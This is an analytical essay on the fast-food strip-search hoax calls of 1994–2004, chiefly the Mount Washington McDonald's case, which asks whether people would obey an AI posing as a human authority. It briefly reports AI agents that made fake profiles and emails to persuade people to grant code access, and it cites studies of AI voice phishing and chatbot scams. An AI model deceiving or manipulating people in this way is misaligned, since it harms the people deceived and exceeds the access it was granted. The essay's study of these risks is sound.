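# Hoax-call compliance as evidence on obeying remote, unverified authority

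## The hoax calls and the question they are used to answer

Between 1994 and 2004, a man telephoned fast-food restaurants and shops across the United States and claimed to be a police officer. He usually told the manager on duty that someone had stolen a purse or wallet, and described the suspect loosely enough to fit someone on the premises, most often a young female employee. He asked the manager to take her into a back office, keep her there and search her while he stayed on the line, sometimes for hours. His orders escalated, each going slightly further than the last. The search moved from belongings to clothing, and some calls ended in sexual assault.

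The firmest figure for a single company comes from a lawsuit over one of the calls. In *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn, Donna J. Summers, and Kim Dockery*, Acree (2009) wrote for the Kentucky Court of Appeals that the caller had succeeded more than thirty times at McDonald's restaurants alone. QSRweb's *Trial set to begin in McDonald's strip-search hoax* (2007), a trade-press summary of reporting by the Louisville Courier-Journal, gives a consistent figure of 32 other McDonald's restaurants. A popular retelling, OK Whatever's *The Infamous Phone Scammer Who Tricked People Into Lewd Acts*, gives only "at least 17" by 2004, but the court's number deserves more trust because it followed a long discovery process. The national figure comes from detectives, who told the Louisville television station WHAS11 that the caller had brought about at least 70 strip searches by telephone over nine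 years, with calls to restaurants in as many as 30 states. This figure counts searches that took place, though popular accounts often give it as the number of reported calls. The total number of calls he made is unknown.

The estimated start date also changed. In the spring of 2004, investigators thought the calls had begun in 1999, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Strip-search hoax creates headaches for restaurants*, which listed Taco Bell, Wendy's, Burger King and Applebee's among the targets. The court later put the start in 1994. No court has established who the caller was. In October 2006, a jury acquitted the man tried for the best-documented call, made to a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, on 9 April 2004 (Associated Press, 2006). The court and the police assumed that one man made every call, but this has not been proven.

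The police officers who investigated the calls disagreed about the people who had followed the orders. Joseph Arpaio, the sheriff of Maricopa County in Arizona, told reporters that the managers were "ignorant" and should face charges where the facts warranted them. Victor Flaherty, a police sergeant in Massachusetts, said that managers in his cases would not be charged, because the police "felt they were victims, too". This reflects a disagreement about why the managers obeyed. The calls are weak evidence about anybody else if the managers were unusually foolish. But if they were ordinary people in a situation that would have caught many others, the calls help show how far a voice on a telephone can direct a stranger's conduct, and the same might hold for a computer-generated voice.

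### Terms

A hoax call is one in which someone falsely claims an official role and tells the listener to act against a third person. In ordinary telephone fraud, the listener is the victim. The restaurant manager was an intermediary, the person who receives the orders and carries them out on someone else. An intermediary has less to lose by complying than a fraud victim does, at least in the short run, but is in the room with someone who may be protesting. These two differences have opposite effects on compliance, so a result about people who give away their own money cannot be applied to intermediaries without further argument.

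Compliance means doing what someone asks or orders, for whatever reason. Obedience is narrower and means following an order because you believe the person giving it has the right to do so. One of the Arizona calls, to a Taco Bell, involved both. The caller had the manager detain a customer, who submitted to a search after hearing that she would otherwise go to jail. The threat is enough to explain her compliance. The manager was obeying if the manager believed that the caller was a police officer and that a police officer had the right to give such an order. Video of the incident would not have shown this difference, because obedience depends on what the person believed.

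The caller was a remote authority, meaning a person or system that gives orders by voice or text without being present. Investigators traced some of the calls to a public telephone in Panama City, Florida, more than 600 miles from the restaurant in Mount Washington. The caller could not lock a door or touch anyone, so someone present had to carry out every act in those offices.

He was also an unverified authority, meaning that the listener had not confirmed his identity through a separate channel. A name, a rank or a confident manner confirms nothing if it comes over the same line as the orders, because an impostor can supply all of them. The listener can confirm the caller's identity with a call-back check, which means hanging up and calling the claimed authority on an independently known number. Even a real officer on the telephone is unverified until someone has checked, so the term describes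 what the listener knows and leaves open whether the claim is true.

### The inference

The argument from the hoax calls to artificial intelligence has four steps.

1. People obeyed an unseen human voice.
2. They did so because they believed its claim to authority.
3. An AI can produce the same belief.
4. So people would obey an AI posing as human.

The AI in question is undisclosed, meaning that people take it for a human. Someone might also follow orders from a disclosed AI, which they know to be an AI, because they accept that it speaks for the police. That belief differs from the one the managers reported, so the calls provide no evidence about it.

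The inference has no known author. The nearest published argument about AI that uses the calls runs in the opposite direction, with the AI as the dupe and restaurant workers as examples of sturdier judgment. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, discusses how easily users can talk large language models, the systems behind chatbots, out of their instructions. It compares these models with a worker at a drive-through window. The essay argues that the worker would not hand over the contents of the cash drawer to a customer who ordered a cheeseburger and then demanded the money, because people have layers of defence: instincts about what is normal, norms learned through repeated dealings with others, and workplace procedures such as approvals. People also have an "interruption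 reflex" that makes them stop and think again when something feels off. The essay treats the hoax calls as an exception, a case where the trick worked on restaurant workers.

Two claims in the essay still matter for the four steps. Schneier and Raghavan hold that most people recognise a scam most of the time, which would make the managers who complied a minority, but they give no count to support this. They also argue that confidence tricks succeed because a long series of exchanges gradually wears away the victim's grasp of the situation, and they cite the hoax call, which took a long telephone conversation, as an example. On that account, a badge, real or claimed, is only part of why the managers complied. This is awkward for step 2 but may help step 3, since holding a long conversation takes a program few resources.

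Other writers have argued for parts of the inference without citing the hoax calls. *The Grandparent Scam* (2024), a preprint on fraud against older people, likens scammers who pose as police to the experimenter in Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, where volunteers followed orders to give what they believed were electric shocks. This parallel cannot show that fraud victims pay for the same reason that Milgram's volunteers pressed the switches, and the victims are giving up their own money rather than acting as intermediaries. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum essay, concludes that an artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, could easily gather large numbers of people to do its bidding. Its evidence is people who have wrecked their lives under the influence of existing chatbots, through romantic attachment, religious awe or a sense of special insight,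 and it grants that these people are probably more mentally ill than average. The essay describes compliance out of devotion, with no claim to police authority, and most of these people presumably knew they were talking to a chatbot.

### What would count as evidence for each step

The case record is enough to establish the first step if the claim is only that this happened, because courts, police and several companies accept that people carried out the caller's orders. But those people could be a few of those who answered the phone or nearly all of them, and even at the Mount Washington restaurant two employees refused to go along. Someone who wants to know how an ordinary worker would respond needs the proportion, though even a small one may alarm someone worried about a system that can place thousands of calls.

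The second step raises the question of cause, and there is plenty of testimony on it, but from people with a stake in the answer. The assistant manager in Mount Washington, who was a party to the Kentucky lawsuit, said in ABC News' *Strip-Search Case Closed?* (2006), "I honestly thought he was a police officer." A spokesman for Wendy's, who had a company to defend, told reporters that staff in four Boston-area restaurants "thought they were responding to direct orders from the police". According to Acree's summary, the expert witnesses in the Kentucky lawsuit all agreed that a strong human instinct to obey perceived authority brought about the events. That instinct cannot by itself explain why some workers in the same building refused.

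Acree also wrote that the evidence supported a finding that training or warnings would have stopped the hoax from succeeding again, which is better evidence for step 2. If that finding is right, the managers' conduct depended on a belief that one memo could have corrected, as step 2 implies. But besides correcting that belief, a warning tells staff what the company wants of them and gives them permission to hang up. Isolating the effect of the claim to authority requires keeping the orders the same and varying only who appears to give them, as laboratory studies in Milgram's line and field experiments by telephone do.

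Step 3 combines the belief that the voice or text comes from a human being with the belief that this person holds an official position. A system might produce the first belief but not the second. Experiments can test both, for instance by asking listeners to judge a voice clone, synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. Straight Arrow News' *What is ‘Social Engineering?’* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that AI agents working on cyber-security exercises had created fake profiles and emails to persuade real people to let them edit real code, without explicit instructions to deceive anyone. This is some evidence from outside the laboratory about the first belief, but nothing in the report suggests that the fake people held any power to command.

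The obvious evidence for the last step is an experiment in which an AI makes the request and researchers record who complies. WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) described one conducted by text. Nearly half of the subjects fulfilled the scammer's request when it came from an AI chatbot, compared with fewer than one in five when it came from a human. The subjects also rated the chatbot much higher for trust. This is strong evidence that an AI can get people to comply, at least in that setting. It is weak evidence about obedience, because someone who has gained a person's trust over a series of messages can get compliance without any right to give orders.

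*AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* is closer to the hoax calls. It covers voice phishing, which is deception by telephone to obtain information, money or an action. It reports that 16.5 per cent of responses to AI-powered scam requests counted as compliance, a figure that includes people who answered "unsure". The odds of compliance in a scenario involving the police and a grandmother were about three times those for a generic account scam. For a cloned voice of a sister in distress they were more than five times as high, so claiming official standing was not the most effective approach tested. Neither experiment appears to have asked its subjects to act against somebody else, and an ethics board would be very unlikely to approve the orders the hoax caller gave. If the hoax calls add anything to direct tests of AI, it is probably at this extreme, where an intermediary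 seriously harms a third person on a stranger's word.

The phishing study has a compliance rate, the number of people who complied divided by the number who received the order, but the hoax calls do not. The record of the calls is distorted by selection on success, meaning that only attempts that worked are on file, because a manager who hung up on the caller had little to report and the police had little to investigate. The trick could therefore have led to seventy searches whether it nearly always worked or nearly always failed.

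## The Mount Washington call of 9 April 2004

Outsiders can follow the call to the McDonald's in Mount Washington, near Louisville, more closely than any of the other hoax calls. A security camera filmed the office, and the people involved testified at a criminal trial in 2006 and a civil trial in 2007. The fullest account is the Kentucky Court of Appeals' *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn* (2009), in which three judges reviewed the civil verdict. The main gap in the evidence is the caller's voice, which WHAS11 reported that nobody recorded, so every account of his instructions comes from someone he spoke to. Some of these people had a lot at stake. Donna Summers, the assistant manager who answered the telephone, was suing McDonald's and defending herself against Louise Ogborn, the employee she had searched. Summers's fiancé, Walter Nix, testified for the prosecution under a plea deal.

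### The accusation and the search

Ogborn was 18. She clocked out of her afternoon shift at 4:44 p.m. and had agreed to eat and then work a second shift for an absent colleague. On the video, Summers answers the telephone at about 4:56. The caller told his usual story of a stolen purse or wallet. Summers decided that his description of the thief fitted Ogborn, so he did not need to know who was on shift.

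Ogborn told ABC News that Summers said the officer had their store manager, Lisa Siddons, on another line. The appeals court's account omits this claim, but it would have helped the caller a great deal by making the order seem to have the backing of someone Summers really did answer to, and by giving her a reason not to ring Siddons, who apparently knew already. Summers could have disproved the claim by calling Siddons, and the rest of the caller's story by calling the local police station.

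On the caller's instructions, Summers then told Ogborn that she could either let her managers search her in the office or be arrested and searched at the police station. Ogborn spoke to the caller and agreed to the office search, which probably seemed gentler. Choosing arrest would have exposed the hoax, because no officer would have come, but an 18-year-old accused of theft had no reason to think of arrest as a way to check the caller's story.

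The search went in stages until Ogborn had no clothes on. Summers took the clothes, Ogborn's telephone and her other belongings out of the office. Ogborn could no longer call anyone, so only somebody else in the building could check on the caller.

Kim Dockery, the assistant manager due to replace Summers for the evening, had the authority to stop what was happening and had not heard the opening of the call. She gave Ogborn an apron to cover herself and went back to running the restaurant.

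### The search for someone to stand guard

It was a busy Friday evening and Summers could not stay in the office, so the caller told her to bring in a male employee to sit with Ogborn, supposedly until the police arrived. She fetched Jason Bradley, a 27-year-old cook. According to Ogborn, the caller wanted Bradley to make her drop the apron, and Bradley refused. After several minutes on the telephone, he left the office, told Summers in strong language that the situation was unacceptable, and returned to work. Summers carried on despite this objection from a colleague who had heard the caller himself.

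The caller asked Summers whether she was married. She said she was engaged, and he told her to call in her fiancé. Nix, a 43-year-old exterminator who had never worked for McDonald's, arrived within 15 minutes. The request was perhaps the strangest so far, because a real officer would have had little reason to put a stranger's partner in charge of a suspect. Summers told ABC News that she did not question it and that she trusted Nix completely.

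Nix stayed for nearly two hours and was alone with Ogborn for most of that time. The orders grew worse, and by the end Nix had assaulted her physically and sexually. Summers and Dockery looked in briefly now and then. According to ABC News, each time Summers came back, Nix threw Ogborn the apron and told her to keep quiet, so Summers saw much less than the camera recorded. The Kentucky Court of Appeals found that Summers did not learn of the assaults until later.

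Ogborn objected throughout. She asked for her clothes and for permission to leave, and the court noted that her managers felt some sympathy but refused. She also says she asked Summers to call the police, and that Summers replied that they were still waiting for the officer. Summers denies this. If Ogborn's account is right, she proposed something close to a call-back check, and Summers turned it down because she believed the police were already involved. Even without that exchange, the long wait was a warning, because the caller claimed to be from the police and no officer had come.

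### How the call ended

After Nix left, Summers brought in Thomas Simms, a 58-year-old maintenance man, to take the telephone and watch Ogborn. Simms refused to do what the caller asked. The court and press accounts agree up to this point but differ on the order of the next events.

In the court's version, Simms and several other employees worked out that the caller was a fraud, and the call ended. Someone then contacted Siddons, who came to the restaurant and called the police. In ABC News's version, Simms told Summers what the caller had just asked him to do. Startled, Summers rang Siddons, who said she had been asleep. Summers realised only then that the caller had lied about having Siddons on the line, which discredited the rest of his story.

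The order matters for explaining why Summers stopped complying. In the court's version, the staff's own doubts were enough, and contact with Siddons came afterwards. In ABC News's version, a check through a separate channel settled the question. Summers rang her own manager rather than the police, so this was not quite a call-back check, but it worked in the same way. Both versions may be partly right. Simms and his colleagues could have made up their minds before Summers did, and the judges did not need to settle the sequence to decide the appeal. In both versions, a refusal came first. In ABC News's account, Summers could have called Siddons hours earlier, but she did so only after someone had given her a reason to.

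Accounts also differ on how long the call lasted. By the court's times, Ogborn was in the office from shortly after 4:56 p.m. until past 9 p.m., about four hours, though the judges wrote "more than three hours" elsewhere in the opinion. The Associated Press gave three and a half hours for the conversation, and CBS News gave the same figure for the detention. The accounts may differ because the call ended at about 8:30 p.m. and Ogborn stayed in the office while Siddons and then the police arrived, but this is a guess.

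Afterwards an employee used the telephone company's call-return service to get the caller's number. Until the police traced it to Florida, the detective on the case, Buddy Stump, thought the caller was at a pay phone near the restaurant, watching the police arrive. If a detective could make that mistake, Summers had little chance of telling from the call alone that the caller was hundreds of miles away.

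### Who complied and who refused

Four people dealt with the caller as possible intermediaries. Summers and Nix carried out his orders, while Bradley and Simms refused. When Bradley refused, the caller asked for someone else, and he kept asking until he reached Nix, who did not work in the building but did as he was told. This split does not show a compliance rate of one half, because a caller who can keep asking for replacements needs only one willing person.

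The orders also differed in seriousness. Summers detained and searched an employee and brought in other people to guard her. Of the three men she put on the telephone, Bradley and Simms stopped almost at once. As Ogborn and Summers described it, they refused when the caller wanted the apron removed, which was far less than what Nix went on to do. The worst acts of the evening are the main reason people still cite the case, but they are evidence only about Nix's obedience.

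Escalation explains part of the pattern. Summers had been following the caller's orders from the first minute, whereas Bradley and Simms walked into the office to find a colleague without her clothes and a caller asking for more. But Nix also came in partway through, and he complied. One difference is that his fiancée had asked him to come. His lawyer, Kathleen Schmidt, stressed this in ABC News' *Man Gets 5 Years for Role in Fast-Food Strip Search Ploy* (2006), along with his psychological makeup and his IQ. Nix testified that he thought he was following an officer's orders and that the caller "had control of his mind". This may be sincere, but a man convicted of sexual abuse has an obvious reason to say so. Some people also take an order as permission for something they were willing to do anyway, and nothing in the case rules that out for Nix.

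It is also hard to tell why Bradley refused. WHAS11 reported that he and Simms both suspected a hoax, and both later became witnesses for McDonald's. But according to the court, Bradley told Summers at the time that the situation was unacceptable. That is an objection to Ogborn's treatment, and it would apply even if the caller were a real policeman. Bradley also went back to work without telling the police, which would be odd for someone sure that he had just spoken to an impostor. If he did believe the caller and still refused, then a convincing impersonation is not always enough to make people obey, which counts against the second step of the inference to AI, that people obeyed because they believed the claim to authority.

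At least in ABC News's account, Simms's refusal had more effect because he repeated the order to Summers. She had been hearing the caller's instructions a piece at a time and had not heard most of what the caller said to Nix. Hearing one of the instructions from a colleague seems to have made her see how strange it was.

### Ogborn's own submission

Popular accounts sometimes treat Ogborn as another person who obeyed the caller. McDonald's argued similarly in court that she had stayed voluntarily to clear her name and keep her job. According to the Associated Press, the company also argued that she should have realised the caller was not a police officer.

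The judges rejected the claim of consent, pointing out that Ogborn "also faced the real authority of her supervisors". Summers was her manager and had undisputed power over her job. Ogborn had no clothes and no telephone, and she was under threat of arrest. She thought the door was locked, and a guard was always between her and the exit. These pressures would account for her submission even if she had doubted the caller.

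Ogborn's belief in the caller also had a different basis from that of Summers, who had only his word. The judges concluded from the record that only Summers had told Ogborn that the local police were on the line. Ogborn did speak to the caller, but by then her manager had vouched for him, and she told ABC News that she trusted her manager to do what was right.

The judges compared Ogborn's position with that of a man in a 1949 Kentucky case. A railway inspector claiming to be a detective had accused the man of stealing golf clubs and told him to get into a car. The 1949 court held that he did not have to stop and ask whether the order was within an officer's powers. A frightened suspect would struggle to question an officer, whereas Summers could have hung up and made another call at any point.

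Summers's conduct is evidence about obedience to a remote, unverified authority, while Ogborn's is mostly evidence about coercion by people in the room. Convincing Summers gave the caller the use of her real power over her staff, including Ogborn. An AI that convinced one manager would gain the same kind of power, and it would not have to deceive the employee separately.

### The criminal and civil cases

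McDonald's dismissed Summers, and prosecutors charged her with unlawful imprisonment. She entered an Alford plea to a misdemeanour and served a year of probation. A defendant who enters such a plea accepts that the evidence is enough for a conviction but does not admit guilt, so her conviction does not settle what she believed during the call.

Nix pleaded guilty to sexual abuse, sexual misconduct and unlawful imprisonment. In March 2006 he received a five-year prison sentence, of which he had to serve at least two years, under a deal that required him to testify against the man accused of making the call. The judge, Thomas Waller, had watched the video and found it "absolutely amazing" that anyone could do such things because of a telephone call.

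The accused man was David Stewart, of Florida. On 31 October 2006 a jury acquitted him of all charges, including impersonating a police officer and soliciting sexual abuse. Detectives had relied on shop video that they said showed him buying a calling card. His lawyer disputed that the man in the video was Stewart, and argued that buying a card would not prove who had made the calls. After the acquittal, the parties to the civil suit referred to an unknown caller.

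Ogborn sued McDonald's, Summers and Dockery. In October 2007 the jury found against McDonald's for sexual harassment, false imprisonment, negligence and failing to keep its premises safe. It awarded her $1,111,312 in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages. Summers had brought her own claim against McDonald's for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which covers outrageous conduct that deliberately or recklessly causes severe distress. She won $100,000 in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages.

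The jurors assigned half of the fault to the caller. The trial judge nevertheless held McDonald's liable for the whole sum, and the appeals court agreed, because nobody had made the caller a party to the case. The appeals court upheld Ogborn's award but cut Summers's punitive damages from ten times her compensation to four times, or $400,000, which the judges treated as the limit. They also thought that some of her distress might be due to lapses in her own judgment, "however psychologically justified". McDonald's later settled for an undisclosed amount, according to a law firm's note on the case (Horvitz & Levy, 2010).

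The jury also found that Summers and Dockery had not been negligent, meaning that they had not failed to take ordinary care. The jurors had watched more than an hour of the security video, Fox News reported. Their finding does not necessarily mean that a reasonable manager could have acted as the two women did, which would support the view that the managers who fell for the hoax were ordinary people. McDonald's argued that the jury had found that both women treated Ogborn with ordinary care, and that the company therefore could not be liable through them. The appeals court called this deduction "erroneous" and held that the women's deliberate acts still amounted to sexual harassment, whatever the answer on negligence.

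The verdict is weak evidence about how most managers would behave. The jury had to divide blame among particular defendants, and it had heard that one of them, McDonald's, knew about the hoax and kept quiet. Jurors who thought Summers had been foolish might still have decided that the company should pay.

### The dispute over warnings

The case against McDonald's depended on what the company had known about earlier hoaxes and whom it had told. The appeals court wrote that its legal department was "fully aware" of the hoaxes and had documented them. According to the judges, the evidence supported the conclusion that management had consciously decided not to train or warn restaurant staff about them, to protect the company's image. McDonald's had also trained staff to cooperate with the police without telling employees that someone was faking police investigations to deceive its restaurants.

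McDonald's gave a very different account in a statement that ABC News published as *McDonald's Response* (2005). The company claimed to have given managers guidance about such calls several times before the incident. It also quoted its operations manual, available in every US restaurant, which forbade staff to search anyone or detain people against their will. According to the manual, "no legitimate law enforcement agency" would ask for such a search, and staff were to report any such request to the local police at once. QSRweb reported that a lawyer for the company added at the civil trial that managers had received a companywide voicemail about the calls.

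There is some reason to be cautious about McDonald's own account, including its statement about the manual. That statement dates from November 2005, 19 months after the call, and McDonald's did not say when it had added the warning. None of the Mount Washington employees whom ABC News interviewed could recall seeing it. Nation's Restaurant News reported that McDonald's had to pay Ogborn's pretrial costs of obtaining documents and testimony because it had withheld evidence from her.

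In reviewing Summers's claim, the appeal judges had to accept the evidence in her favour as true and could not decide for themselves which witnesses to believe. They found only that the jury had enough evidence for its decision, not that no warning ever went out. The two accounts may be compatible, since a company can put a rule in a manual or leave a message for managers and still fail to train the person who answers the telephone.

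The dispute affects how much the call shows about obedience. If Summers knew of a rule against searches and broke it because a policeman told her to, then the caller's supposed authority was strong enough to override her employer's. If she had never seen the rule, the caller's orders contradicted no instruction she knew of, and cooperating was roughly what she had been trained to do. The second reading fits the evidence better. It makes the call a less dramatic example of obedience, though perhaps a more worrying one for employers, because Summers could have thought she was doing her job properly.

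### The expert witnesses

The judges dealt with the psychology of the case in one footnote, which records that the experts agreed on an instinct to obey. This is a summary of testimony about a cause, though other writers could easily quote it as a finding of the court. The footnote contains no estimate of how many people would have done what Summers did, and no comparison with how she would have responded to the same orders from a caller who did not claim to be a policeman.

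The testimony also helped the case against McDonald's. The company argued that it could not have anticipated how its managers would respond, and its lawyers, according to WHAS11, blamed Summers for failing to recognise a hoax. If people commonly obey a supposed officer, her response becomes easier to foresee and the company's silence harder to excuse. The experts may still have been right, but the jury only had to decide whether McDonald's should have expected the hoax to work again, and the company's own files of earlier cases were enough to show that, whatever the psychological cause.

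Other explanations fit the same facts. Jeff Gardere, a clinical psychologist, suggested to ABC News that the caller chose fast-food restaurants because their staff work from fixed procedures and don't know what to do once someone takes them beyond those procedures. The court's finding about training suggests that Summers may have cooperated with a supposed officer because McDonald's had taught her to. Instinct, a habit of following procedures and an employer's training could each have produced the behaviour on the video, and Summers may have been acting on all three.

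## The other calls and the missing count of failures

Other cases might help distinguish between the possible explanations for Donna Summers's conduct, because the staff worked for many companies and the caller did not always claim to be a policeman. The table compares eight cases from 1999 to 2004.

| Place and date | Claimed role | What happened | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackfoot, Idaho, December 1999 | Police officer | The manager of a pizza parlour strip-searched a 16-year-old server | Unclear | A coworker came in and confronted the caller, who hung up |
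| Davenport, Iowa, January 2003 | Regional manager of the chain | An Applebee's assistant manager strip-searched a waitress | 90 minutes | Unclear |
| Hinesville, Georgia, February 2003 | Police officer, company director or both | McDonald's staff subjected a 19-year-old employee to a strip search and an invasive body search | About 30 minutes | The employee put a stop to it |
| Rapid City, South Dakota, June 2003 | Police officer | A Hardee's manager detained and strip-searched a server, who also alleged sexual touching | Two to three hours | Unclear |
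| Panama City, Florida, July 2003 | Police officer | A Winn-Dixie assistant manager strip-searched an employee | Unclear, but prolonged | Another manager came in to fetch some keys |
| Salt Lake County, Utah, October 2003 | Police officer | Applebee's staff made a 42-year-old waitress undress | Unclear | Unclear |
| Plymouth County, Massachusetts, February 2004 | Police officer | Managers at four Wendy's restaurants strip-searched employees | Unclear | Unclear |
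| Fountain Hills, Arizona, March 2004 | Police officer | A Taco Bell manager strip-searched a 17-year-old customer | Unclear | Unclear |

### What the cases have in common

Popular accounts of the hoax tend to share a small town, a manager on duty alone, a back office, orders that grow by small steps, and someone who walks in and ends it. Some of these features may have helped the caller, while others may only reflect how police and newspapers learned of the cases.

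The small-town pattern is the easiest to doubt. Blackfoot and Hinesville fit it, but the Wendy's restaurants were in the Boston area and the Applebee's was in Utah's most populous county. Small towns may also be overrepresented in the known cases, because a strip search at a restaurant is bigger news there than in Chicago. Even if the caller preferred small towns, their staff were not necessarily easier to fool. If staff everywhere were equally likely to comply and nine in ten of his calls went to small towns, about nine in ten of his successes would come from them.

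The private room is nearly part of the definition of a strip-search hoax, since a manager would hardly conduct the search at the counter. Being alone is more likely to be a real cause of compliance, because a manager who is alone has no second manager to consult. But some of the people who complied were with colleagues, who are not much of a safeguard if they have all heard the same threat. In Salt Lake County, according to Deseret News' *Restaurant falls for strip search prank* (2003), the caller threatened the other employees with arrest unless the waitress undressed. In Hinesville, a supervisor and a maintenance worker both took part.

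Escalation appears in the more detailed accounts. In Rapid City, the caller first had the manager search for stolen money, then for drugs when the manager found no money. Much of this detail comes from participants and their lawyers, and a gradual slide is easier to excuse than one outrageous act. There is video of the Mount Washington case, but most of the other accounts depend on memory.

The most interesting pattern is that of a newcomer ending the call, but the evidence for it is thin. Someone from outside the room ended the search in Blackfoot and in Panama City, much as Thomas Simms's refusal helped to end the one in Mount Washington. In Hinesville, the employee stopped the search after half an hour, according to Overlawyered, a legal blog hostile to lawsuits like hers. Two other newcomers, the Hinesville maintenance worker and Walter Nix, made things worse by going further than the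 managers who had sent for them.

A newcomer might see through the hoax, plausibly because he has not already gone along with the earlier orders. But selective reporting could produce the same pattern. A colleague who walks in on a search is a witness and may well call the police. If the caller instead hangs up when he has had enough, the manager may go on believing that the call came from a policeman, and the employee may be too ashamed to complain.

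### Police officers, company officials and threats

The caller's claimed role matters for step 2 of the inference to AI, which concerns belief in the caller's authority. Most of the callers in the table claimed to be police officers. The Davenport caller claimed to be a regional manager, and CBS News' *Strip-Search Hoaxer* reported that the caller sometimes posed as a company official elsewhere. So the hoax could work even when the caller didn't claim to be a police officer. The record doesn't show which role worked better, because police officers may dominate the list only because he posed as one more often.

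The caller may sometimes have claimed both police and company authority. The Associated Press' *Appeals court* (2006) described the Hinesville caller as a supposed police officer, while PLANSPONSOR's *Strip Search Hoax Case Questions McDonald's Role* (2006) said he claimed to be director of operations for the company that ran the restaurant. A third version reconciles these accounts by saying the supervisor thought the caller was a policeman who had the director beside him. The Mount Washington caller similarly claimed to have the store manager on another line. If the third version is right, the Hinesville supervisor may have been obeying the police, the employer or both.

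Fear is another possible motive. Peggy Faulkner, a sheriff's deputy in Salt Lake County, told Deseret News that people went along because they were "concerned they are going to get arrested". They could have been complying without obeying, but the threat works only if people believe the caller is who he says he is. Her account therefore supports the part of step 2 about belief more than the part about authority.

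The Hinesville case also raises doubts about the Kentucky court's view that warnings would have stopped the hoax. According to Overlawyered, McDonald's had warned the company that ran the restaurant in 1999 and 2001, and the hoax still worked there in 2003. A memo to a restaurant's owners may never reach the supervisor who answers the phone. The employee's lawyers argued that the warnings had not been effective, but the federal courts did not have to decide whether a better warning would have worked. They released McDonald's from the case because they found that it did not fully control the restaurant and had not taken on a duty to protect her.

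### Calls that failed

Utah deputies investigating the Applebee's case found that the same caller had contacted two other local Applebee's restaurants, where employees did not take him seriously. This is the best evidence of failed calls, and the caller's one success in three attempts is the closest thing in the record to a compliance rate.

The 33 per cent success rate comes from only three calls, and the way they were found inflates it. Deputies learned of the two failures only because they were already investigating a success nearby. If the caller had tried three restaurants in another county and all three had hung up, nobody would have written a police report. Excluding the restaurant that prompted the investigation leaves two calls and no successes. Neither figure is strong evidence about managers in general.

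Staff at the restaurant that complied also did so in steps. The employee who answered gave the caller the names of waitresses, and he then chose one for the search. If a worker elsewhere described her colleagues and then hung up, any tally of searches would count that call as a failure, although she had followed some of his instructions.

Faulkner said people fell for the prank "more often than not". Hers is the only estimate of the rate from a police officer in these reports, and it contradicts what her own department had just found. She may have based it on cases from other states, which she would have heard about because the hoax had worked.

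The Panama City case offers weaker evidence that some calls failed. Winn-Dixie's regional security director said that the chain and other groceries had received a number of such calls, according to the Associated Press' *Fla. Grocery Manager Accused of Strip-Searching Woman*. He knew of no other employee arrested as a result in his district, which covered Alabama and parts of four other states. The other calls may have failed, but the absence of arrests is poor evidence of this because police elsewhere often declined to arrest the managers who complied.

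The Massachusetts calls point the other way. The Associated Press named restaurants in West Bridgewater, Abington, Whitman and Wareham, all of which the caller apparently reached in one night. ABC News counted three in one day. If he was calling only the Wendy's restaurants in that part of the state, he cannot have had many to call, so his success rate that night must have been high, but it could have been low if he was also trying other chains.

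Telephone records could help count failed hoax calls, because they list calls whether or not anyone complied. Detectives recovered a calling card that they said someone had used to call nine restaurants within a year. One was a Burger King in Idaho, where, according to ABC News, a caller had told a female manager to strip-search a male employee. The card does not show who made the calls, and it is unclear what happened at the other eight restaurants. If all nine restaurants received hoax calls, knowing the other eight outcomes would give a compliance rate for that card, but someone using several cards could have made many more calls.

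According to the blog Overlawyered, which gives no source, the caller would try dozens of restaurants until he found someone who believed him. One person can make an enormous number of calls, though. The Los Angeles Times' *How Police Got Lewd Caller's Number* describes an unrelated case from 1988 in which police monitoring a suspect's telephone recorded more than 1,000 calls in a week and suspected that almost all of them were lewd. By comparison, 7,000 hoax calls over ten years would be fewer than two a day.

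Many of the hoax calls also screened out anyone who refused to accept a collect call. Faulkner said that the caller usually called collect, so the restaurant had to agree to pay for the call, and she thought that this alone should have warned the staff. He also called collect in the Taco Bell case behind the Southern District of Georgia's *Fogal v. Coastal Restaurant Management, Inc* (2004). The people who stayed on the line were therefore probably more cooperative, or less suspicious, than restaurant staff as a whole.

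### The arithmetic of attempts and successes

The usual total of about 70 calls has the same weakness. Dan Jablonski, a former FBI agent whom a fast-food chain had hired to investigate, told CBS News in 2004 that he had documented about 70 hoax calls through lawsuits, newspaper reports and police. All three sources tend to leave out managers who hung up. McDonald's files probably had the same slant, because a legal department hears mainly about calls that lead to claims. The Kentucky Court of Appeals noted evidence that "all or most" of the calls known to the company had resulted in injury, but we would expect that in such files whether managers complied often or rarely.

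This is selection on success, and collecting more successful calls does not correct it. A researcher could find 700 of them and still not know whether the caller had failed 10 times or 100,000 times.

Suppose exactly 70 calls succeeded. If the caller made 140 attempts, half of them worked. If he made 700, 10 per cent worked, and if he made 7,000, 1 per cent did.

Some successful calls probably went unreported, which would push the estimate back up. CBS News found that embarrassed restaurant officials were often reluctant to publicise the calls and that police had only recently noticed a connection between them. In the spring of 2004, investigators believed the Fountain Hills victim was the first who was a customer. But Andrew Wolfson's 2005 investigation for the Louisville Courier-Journal, *A hoax most cruel*, included a 14-year-old customer in Juneau, Alaska, whom a Taco Bell manager had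 searched nine months earlier. Since national investigators missed that case, they could have missed others.

The success rate therefore depends on two unknown numbers, the number of attempts and the share of successes that were recorded. With 70 recorded successes, the rate is 70 divided by the product of those two numbers.

| Attempts | Every success recorded | Half recorded | One in ten recorded |
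|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 50% | 100% | Impossible |
| 700 | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| 7,000 | 1% | 2% | 10% |

One of the nine cells is impossible because it would require 700 successes from 140 calls. The other eight are consistent with the record, and the evidence on reporting is too imprecise to distinguish between them.

These are also rates per call, whereas a compliance rate counts people. The caller in Mount Washington gave orders to four possible intermediaries. If each person had a 10 per cent chance of complying, independently of the others, a caller who could try four people would find at least one who complied in about 34 per cent of restaurants. The success rate per call could therefore be fairly high even if the rate per person were low.

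### What holds at any rate

Some conclusions hold no matter how many people hung up. A caller can get a person to seriously harm someone in the same room, and this happened too often, and in too many companies, for one strange manager or one badly run restaurant to explain it. The companies had good reason to warn their staff whatever the compliance rate was, because the number of people harmed was the same.

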